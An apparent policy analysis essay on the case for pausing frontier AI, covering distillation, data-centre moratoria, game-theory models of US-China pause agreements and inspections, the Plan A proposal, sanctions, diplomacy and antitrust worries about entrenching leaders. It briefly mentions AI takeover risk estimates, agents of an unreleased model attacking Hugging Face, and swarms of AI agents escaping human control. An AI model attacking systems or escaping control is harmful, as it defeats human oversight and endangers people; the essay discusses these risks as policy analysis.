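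Better defences against copying might lengthen the lead before a pause began. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see each action it takes, and resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts. Copying also seems to have helped China most in coding, the skill a developer needs to automate AI research.

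The protection ends once Chinese developers reach the level at which the Americans stopped. After that, they would be doing original work, and each further month of the American pause would add to their lead. The protection could end much sooner if China stole the weights of the best American model, which would close the gap at once. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep out hackers working for a state. This is an argument for using a pause to improve security, since a country that races ahead with poor security may gain no lead over a rival that can steal its models.

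The AI Futures Project also argues that the United States could pause without losing to China, because it could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. For that to work, American officials would have to know how good China's unreleased models were, and the companies would have to keep their chips and research teams ready.

The AI Futures Project gave its example of cutting the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40% to illustrate what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. Lifland, a member of the group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would still have the United States halt as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as the competition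 allowed.

### Refusing the data centres

American towns and states can refuse permission for the data centres where AI is trained, though they have no say over the training itself. On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all. At least twelve states have considered moratoria, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium in March, but it has not become law.

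Local limits are especially prone to leakage, which happens when restricted work moves to places the rule doesn't cover. A training site needs land, a lot of electricity and a good data connection, but it doesn't have to be near its users, so a developer that one county turns away can try another.

Singapore is the clearest example of construction moving elsewhere. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to accept a limited number again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, which has become one of the largest data-centre markets in South-East Asia. Johor also had cheap land and power, so some of them would probably have gone there anyway. The American votes are a month old, so it is too early to know whether builders will go elsewhere.

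Leakage matters less to many voters than to people who fear superintelligence. Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Residents who keep one out of their town get what they wanted, even if the company builds it 50 miles away. For someone who wants to slow AI down, the same vote gains at most the time it takes the company to find another site. A federal moratorium would slow AI more, because developers would have to build abroad.

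### Do others follow?

A lone pause could have a larger effect if others copied it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates his "Race to the Top" theory that responsible companies attract the best recruits and so push their rivals to match them. Companies have shown signs of this. OpenAI followed Anthropic in inviting outside evaluators, though on weaker terms. In November OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, as a possible basis for common limits, and on 4 December Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

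These steps demand much less than stopping work. Anthropic released a model while OpenAI was halted in September. Anthropic delayed training two months later, but it says it did so to meet its own higher standard. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a modest early slowdown would make later ones easier, because officials and companies would learn how to run one, and that China might follow an American example. Nobody has tested either idea. Companies that agreed to stop together might face antitrust objections.

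OpenAI's September halt worked as well as it did because the company knew what it had to repair. It could search its own network for gaps, close them and test the result, and nothing its rivals did made that harder. But nobody knows how long it will take to solve the alignment of much stronger models. A company that waited for a solution could lose its place at the frontier within months, and a country could lose its place within about a year.

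## Would the United States and China keep an agreement to pause?

If the United States and China both paused and kept their word, neither would have to fear falling behind the other. But each would also have a reason to cheat. The strength of that reason depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is, how likely inspectors are to catch cheating, and how the other side would respond.

### Two games

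In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines a leading country and a follower, here the United States and China, that each choose whether to pause or race. Each values its survival at 1 and full control over the technology at another 4. If both make the same choice, each expects half the control, worth 2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The table lists the American payoff first.

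| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever China does, the United States gets more by racing: 3.2 instead of 2.5 if China pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if China races. China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

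Suppose instead that both governments think one country racing alone carries the same 40% chance of catastrophe as both racing. Gan's formula then gives different payoffs when only one of them races.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| United States races | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Now the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Each country does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. With these numbers, pausing is the better choice only for a government that thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to pause.

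The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does best to pause if the other does, when the risk from one country racing alone passes 34%. If the risk were above 70% whether one country raced or both did, each would do best to pause even if the other raced. In the original table, each would also do best to pause whatever the other did if control were worth less than twice as much as survival, instead of four times as much.

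Both governments have to believe the danger is large for a pause to hold. If one thinks the danger is small, it will race, and the other will usually do better to race too, however worried it is.

### How long inspections could hold a deal together

Inspections offer another way out of the prisoner's dilemma by making cheating less attractive. In Gan's model, both countries pay for monitoring before the pause begins. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with the racing payoff of 1.0. A cheat who escapes notice gets 3.2, and an honest country gets 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because a cheat who is caught loses 1.5 compared with staying honest, while one who escapes notice gains only 0.7.

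That chance depends on the response window, the time between the start of the cheating and the point when an answer would come too late. If inspectors would find a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months, the chance of finding one in time is

1 − e^(−m × w)

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still. With a window that long, the monitoring intensity m needs to be only 0.032, which means an average wait of 31 months before a discovery. This monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so both would sign.

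In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more compute and catches up faster. Inspectors then have less time to detect the cheating, and monitoring costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What each country has left | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
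| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. By then the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, though the visible gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

That date depends heavily on the terms. If both countries did the same amount of safety research and inspectors verified it, Gan estimates that the remaining risk would fall by about a third, making a mutual pause worth more to each country and extending cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, when the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign. The agreement would shorten to 10.9 months if a country needed two months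 to restart its programme, or if compute doubled every three months instead of six.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, no agreement could begin.

Even when monitoring is affordable, a race remains an equilibrium because neither country gains by pausing alone. If each expects the other to cheat, both will. Inspections in effect turn a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, into a stag hunt, where each does better by keeping the agreement if it trusts the other to keep it too.

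### What the model takes for granted

The 18.9-month figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan also chose the risks in the payoff table, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for answering a breakout by the leader. If the leader's window shrank too, the agreement might last only 12.4 months. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's estimates for China.

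Deterrence in Gan's model is also weaker than it sounds, because with just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. That may be tolerable if governments weigh risks as rationally as the model assumes, but not if one of them is reckless or misjudges its chances. Reducing the chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. At the prices Gan assumes, this would cost each country 6.7, for a gain of 1.5.

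Other assumptions make cheating look easier than it might be. Gan assumes that a cheater secretly restarts its whole normal research programme. If inspectors were watching nearly all the chips, the cheater would have only the few it had hidden and would take longer to catch up. Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top level of AI first because its research is much faster.

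Greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always help either. The risks are higher in Gan's full simulation than in the payoff table, and a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable and no amount of monitoring could deter the rival. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation could then last until month 10.4. If unrestrained development has only a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the two countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts about three days.

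### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A. It is a story in which the American government makes good decisions and every other country acts in its own interest. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance under a shared limit, pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

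Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the deal is supposed to work without trust. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The group behind the plan expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. During the pause, the expert-level AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

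On this account, China would agree because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That is a plausible reason for China to sign, but the United States would be giving up a lead. Under the plan, Washington agrees because a series of frightening incidents convinces it that it can't control AI while the race continues.

A five-year pause is much longer than any that Gan finds stable in the main example. Plan A acknowledges that the deal might collapse. By 2035 both countries would have expert-level AI and far more chips than today, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. That added danger matters little to someone who thinks an ordinary race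 is 99% likely to kill everyone, but it matters a lot to someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress slow.

The group proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the other's chips, but only if it was willing to lose its own. A government that wanted to break the agreement would then expect to lose most of the chips it needed, and if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with much less compute. But any country that had hidden chips would then have the only large stock, and a false alarm could destroy much of both countries' compute.

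Critics say the plan's political side is less developed than its technical side. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing the inspections and the threat of destruction at length but giving the two countries no procedure for making joint decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says the plan treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain that each side would keep out of self-interest. He reports that individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is constant from year to year, the agreement has about an even chance of surviving from 2029 to 2040.

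### Sanctions and force

In Gan's model, the only punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a series of escalating measures, aimed mainly at countries that stay outside. It begins with inducements to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It then moves to export controls on chips and on the equipment and materials for making them, followed by economic sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, members would disrupt the development of superintelligence directly.

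Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country, or hold back the AI work of any that refused. That seems realistic for most states, because they depend on foreign chips. The outcome is much less clear if the United States or China cheated. Both would sit on the council that governs the agreement, both have nuclear weapons, and neither could easily force the other to stop.

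Disruption could range from a cyberattack to the bombing of a data centre. A government might treat a strike on its most valuable computers as the start of a war, especially if it feared losing control of them just before they gave it a decisive advantage. Using force can also make later inspections harder, as it did in Iran.

Mistakes could be as dangerous as cheating. Gan assumes that every detected breakout is real, but power meters and informants can be wrong. As the response window shrinks, governments would have less time to check an accusation before acting on it. If the accusation were false, resuming training would restart the race and, worse, an airstrike could start a war.

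Trade is a less violent form of pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Gan's figures support the point about second place. If the leader expects 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and cooperation ends at month 10.8, compared with month 25.7 if the follower expects 55%.

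### What the two governments have said

Official talks on AI risk began badly in 2024, when an American delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic worry and wanted to discuss export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

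The Trump administration had little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to begin talks on AI safety, but progress was slow. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* (2026) reports that in July China also founded its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 28 other countries.

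In September, American officials repeatedly rejected a slowdown. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who leads the American side of the talks, said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, quotes him and argues that the administration should test whether China would refuse. After Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, Trump dismissed the companies' fears as a hoax and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He added in a post that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that the country could lose its lead if it added more guardrails (NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*).

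A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But that same week China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026) that the spy chief's article reflected what Xi's government thinks in private. If so, the two governments' situation may be closer to a stag hunt than their public statements suggest. The newspaper also reports that senior American officials doubt anyone could verify or enforce a deal.

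Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). When American officials now refer to a "dialogue on superintelligence", they therefore mean talks about AI in general, not negotiations over a ban. Just after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he would rather not cooperate with China on AI, because the country in the lead doesn't open up to its rival (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

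In November Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control (Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

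Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

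None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither side is ready to slow down but that the two have plenty to discuss. The incident channel could still help a later pause, since a government that quickly receives an explanation of the other's accident is less likely to mistake it for a breakout. Unofficial contacts go back further. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

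The case for negotiating a freeze anyway rests largely on two dangers that Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, describes in The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*. Terrorists or hostile states could use AI to make cyberweapons or new pathogens, and swarms of AI agents could escape human control. Either could hurt both countries, whichever of them built the AI. A government that takes the risk of escape seriously also has less reason to break the agreement in secret, because a rushed project could lose control of its own agents.

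Trump's view leads to the opposite conclusion. If the risk of catastrophe is set to zero in Gan's payoffs, each country gains only 0.6 from a mutual pause, all from saved development costs, while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs 2.7. A government that believes the danger is a hoax has no reason to pay for the inspections, even if it expects them to work.

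## Would limits on who may build AI entrench the companies and countries now ahead?

If the United States and China stuck to an agreement to pause, they would keep their lead over every other country, and the companies with the best models would keep theirs over smaller rivals. Some of those rivals began to object in autumn 2026, after the heads of the leading companies publicly supported slowing down.

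### The complaint from behind

In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy predicts that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer of open AI models backed by the United Arab Emirates, and he thinks its model is about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a private slowdown among the leaders would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, expects companies shut out of the market to sell themselves to a leader or go out of business.

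The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds a financial motive for a joint slowdown. The leading developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and slowing down together would let each spend less without fear of being overtaken by a more aggressive rival. OpenAI's losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, despite record revenue. A freeze would also save the followers money, but they would lose their chance to catch up, while the leaders went on selling the best product.

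Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a broader argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He claims that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against misuse, any more than they could a computer. He argues that a regulator who wants safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The developer's own staff would still have full access. They could retrain the model, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so their lead would grow. Licences would make this worse, because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the leaders already had. Howard would regulate risky uses of AI and leave development unrestricted.

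Some of this has happened without any licence. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, but Claude already writes most of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker, so Anthropic can benefit from models that its competitors can't buy. When Hugging Face wanted to analyse the July attack on its systems, Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity work hindered it, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead.

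The same attack undermines Howard's alternative. He argued that only using a model, not developing it, can do harm. But OpenAI had not released the model whose agents attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that covered only finished products would not have applied to it.

### Why an industry might want rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A rule that keeps out newcomers is worth a lot to a few firms but costs each customer little, so the firms lobby hard for it and customers hardly notice. Economists call the result regulatory capture. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the board approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance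 airlines) in 40 years.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. In parts of the United States, Baptists made the public case, on moral grounds, for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers quietly favored the same laws because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut.

Yandle's story is about who supports a rule, not whether the rule is good. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits on them and later sold the substitutes, but the limits still helped the ozone layer. So Anthropic's interest in a slowdown is a good reason to examine the details of its proposals, where a self-interested supporter would gain most, but a poor reason to reject a slowdown altogether.

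Anthropic has invited evaluators to work inside the company, and Amodei wants a law that would require his competitors to do the same. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes this as a classic way of raising rivals' costs, because a company that has taken on a burden alone gains an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else.

Evaluation could be expensive. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this kind of work, or $200 million a year. If a chip costs $2 an hour to use, the computing to train GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $580 million to $880 million. A year of evaluation at Accenture's price would add roughly a quarter to a third to that. A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators, but part of the cost would be the same for developers of any size.

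Critics also question the evaluators' independence. David Sacks, chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, wrote that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A law could avoid much of this dispute by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

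A rule can favour large firms even when no firm has shaped it for its own benefit. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites to study how the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, affected the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the number of new apps entering Google's app store fell by about half after the law took effect.

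The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, but most proposals for frontier AI would exempt models below some threshold. Most start-ups would never need approval, so Townhall's warning that they would fail an approval process based on model size seems overstated. The burden would fall on the few challengers about to cross the threshold, who are also the most likely to threaten the leaders.

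### May competitors agree to slow down?

American competition law is supposed to protect those challengers, and it may forbid the leading companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. On 18 September 2026, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three endorsed it. The plaintiffs also cite the statement that employees of several labs signed in July. They say a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all paying subscribers. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

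SpaceXAI asked to separate itself from the case and send its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies agreed on anything, and the public evidence that they did is weak. They endorsed the same idea within hours, but Google and Anthropic together released six new models in the two months after the suit.

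A real agreement would carry greater legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh most such agreements against their benefits, but they ordinarily rule a deal between competitors to limit output illegal without considering its purpose. A joint pause is, in form, such a deal. The companies could not count on safety as a defence either. When an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Act.

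The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. There is little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if they sign a pact. Felstead places the risk between these two if each company separately hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible to rivals also help prove in court that an agreement exists.

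Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some conversations about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they don't need one, because they are the frontier and can simply slow down. His argument overlooks that each would still have to trust the other, and that Google would be close behind. Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect cooperation on safety as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. This would let companies compare dangers and test results without giving them general permission to fix the industry's pace.

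Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. But such a law would also protect the leading companies from competition more reliably than any private deal, since no company could break it to win customers. The amount of protection would depend on what the law required of the companies behind them.

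### A six-month gap under different rules

Bellamy estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are six months ahead of his institute. Suppose a leader has that same lead over a follower, both normally advance at the same speed, and a rule applies for a year. The table shows each company's position in months of ordinary progress from the leader's starting point.

| Rule | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap |
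|---|---|---|---|
| None | +12 | +6 | 6 months |
| Freeze on everyone | 0 | −6 | 6 months |
| Cap at the leader's starting level | 0 | 0 | None |
| Freeze on the leader only | 0 | +6 | Follower 6 months ahead |
| Licence that costs each company 3 months | +9 | +3 | 6 months |
| Licence that costs the leader 3 months and the follower 9 | +9 | −3 | 12 months |

A freeze can protect the leader even though it leaves the gap no wider than a race does. Racing hasn't closed the gap between American and Chinese models, but without a freeze the follower would reach the leader's present level in six months, and many customers would find that good enough. The follower might also find a better method and overtake the leader. Anthropic did something like this to OpenAI, and Karpf says Anthropic is now beating OpenAI at its own game. A freeze in early 2023 would have protected OpenAI's lead from Anthropic.

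A cap on how powerful AI systems may be, by contrast, helps the company that is behind. It catches up with the leader within six months, or sooner if it can copy, and the two then have to compete on price and service. In Yandle's terms, the follower is the bootlegger, the party that profits from the rule. The 2023 open letter called for a cap at the level of GPT-4, and Elon Musk signed it in the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

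Letting followers catch up with the leader makes a cap less safe, because by the end of the year more companies can build models as capable as the leader's. One of them might publish its model's weights, as Bellamy's institute does. This matters little if today's frontier models are fairly safe and only stronger ones are dangerous, but if today's models are already dangerous, a cap at their level spreads the danger that a pause is meant to contain.

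Actual proposals use all of these designs. Susan Rice wants the United States to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models. In November, four non-profit groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Such an order would bind only those five companies, so others could overtake them.

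| Proposal | Type of rule | Whom it would probably favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Cap at the leader's level | Followers |
| Rice's freeze | Freeze on new models | Present leaders |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Cap far below the leaders' level | Owners of stronger existing models |
| 2025 statement on superintelligence | Cap above the leaders' level | Followers, once the leaders reach it |
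| Sanders and Casar's bill | Pause until an agency writes rules, plus a permanent cap | Leaders at first |
| Aguirre's safety guarantees | Licence | Whoever can afford the proof |
| Amodei's outline | Speed limit, with tests that can block a model | Depends on thresholds and costs |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Cap that rises as safety improves | Followers, if it holds the leaders back |
| Hardwired pause | Phasing out of chips that can train frontier models | Owners of approved models |
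| Non-profits' lawsuit | Freeze on five companies | Everyone else |

The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is so low that nobody could legally train a model to match the best existing ones. Unless the treaty also restricted those models or made their owners share them, the limit would protect the leaders even more than a freeze at the frontier would, although it is meant to treat everyone alike.

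The smaller companies object to a freeze, which Amodei also rejects, so their complaint doesn't fit his proposal very well. His 60 to 90 day wait would apply to a frontier model with substantially greater capabilities, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. A trailing company whose new model only matched existing ones might not have to wait, so the rule could slow the leaders more.

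Part of Amodei's outline works more like a licence. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post that summarises the outline, says it would let the government block both the training and the release of a model if the risk were unacceptable. Amodei also wants tougher action against distillation, one of the cheapest ways for a follower to catch up. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and that some of their leaders want an AI bill, so these details may matter soon.

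### Two classes of country

A similar dispute arose over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a freeze that reserves nuclear weapons for states that had exploded one before 1 January 1967. The cutoff included China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, but excluded India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. It carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 and more in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, attacked the system as "nuclear apartheid".

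Few countries followed India's example. About 190 have joined the treaty, because most had no bomb programme to give up and the treaty offered them help with civil nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear states to work towards disarmament. But the countries that refused had the motive and the skill to build a bomb, so they were the ones the treaty most needed to restrain. In AI, China best fits that description.

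A freeze would keep China about seven months behind for as long as it lasted, while a cap at the American level would let China catch up, which is why Washington would dislike a cap. In Gan's model, cooperation collapses sooner if the follower expects even a slightly smaller share of control than the leader. Chinese state media have already objected to Amodei's plan on these grounds. *China Daily* called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plan sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The bioweapons ban would be by far the easiest for a country in second place to accept, because it has nothing to do with who is ahead.

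Countries without frontier laboratories have mostly asked for access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution sponsored by more than 140 countries on helping poorer countries develop and use AI. Some leaders have also called at the UN for limits on the race to superintelligence. A country that only wants to use AI can support both, since existing models would stay on sale during a pause, but the two conflict for a country that hopes to build its own frontier models, as the United Arab Emirates seems to. Bellamy, however, spoke for himself and not for its government.

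Such countries have some reason to distrust American rules, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips even to friendly countries. The Montreal Protocol is a better model for winning their support because it gave poorer countries extra time and money to comply. An AI treaty could similarly let countries that are behind advance to an agreed level while the leaders waited, or guarantee them access to the leaders' models. The draft treaty's offer of AI infrastructure to new members is a start, but its limit on training would still leave them dependent on American and Chinese companies for the strongest AI.

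### Would a race spread power more widely?

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that the most important step against concentrated power is not to build superintelligence. Superintelligence could directly replace people and whole organisations, so the chapter expects it to concentrate power in the companies or governments that controlled it, or in the AI itself if nobody did. This challenges the objection that limits would entrench the current leaders, which depends on competition otherwise eroding their position.

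Howard's own reasoning supports part of this, since full access to the best models would help the big companies pull ahead even if no licences were required. Their lead in capability could then grow even if their lead in time stayed the same. If automated research made AI advance four times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two years of progress at today's speed. Rising training costs would also push out weaker competitors.

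So far there is little sign that the leaders are pulling away. China's distance from the frontier has been fairly steady, and Townhall puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. The argument that a race concentrates power therefore depends on a forecast that automated research will widen the lead. If the forecast is right, a freeze now would keep the gap small, and Bellamy's institute might be better off six months behind a leader that has stopped than one that is accelerating. If it is wrong, a freeze would protect the leaders from competitors who might have caught up.

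### Limiting the leaders' advantage

Some supporters of a pause, including the researchers who defend the hardwired pause in Mint, accept that governments would also have to limit the leading companies' market power. A regulator could cap their prices or require them to serve competitors on the same terms as other customers. A pause would weaken a monopolist's usual argument that high profits pay for the next product, because that product would be illegal.

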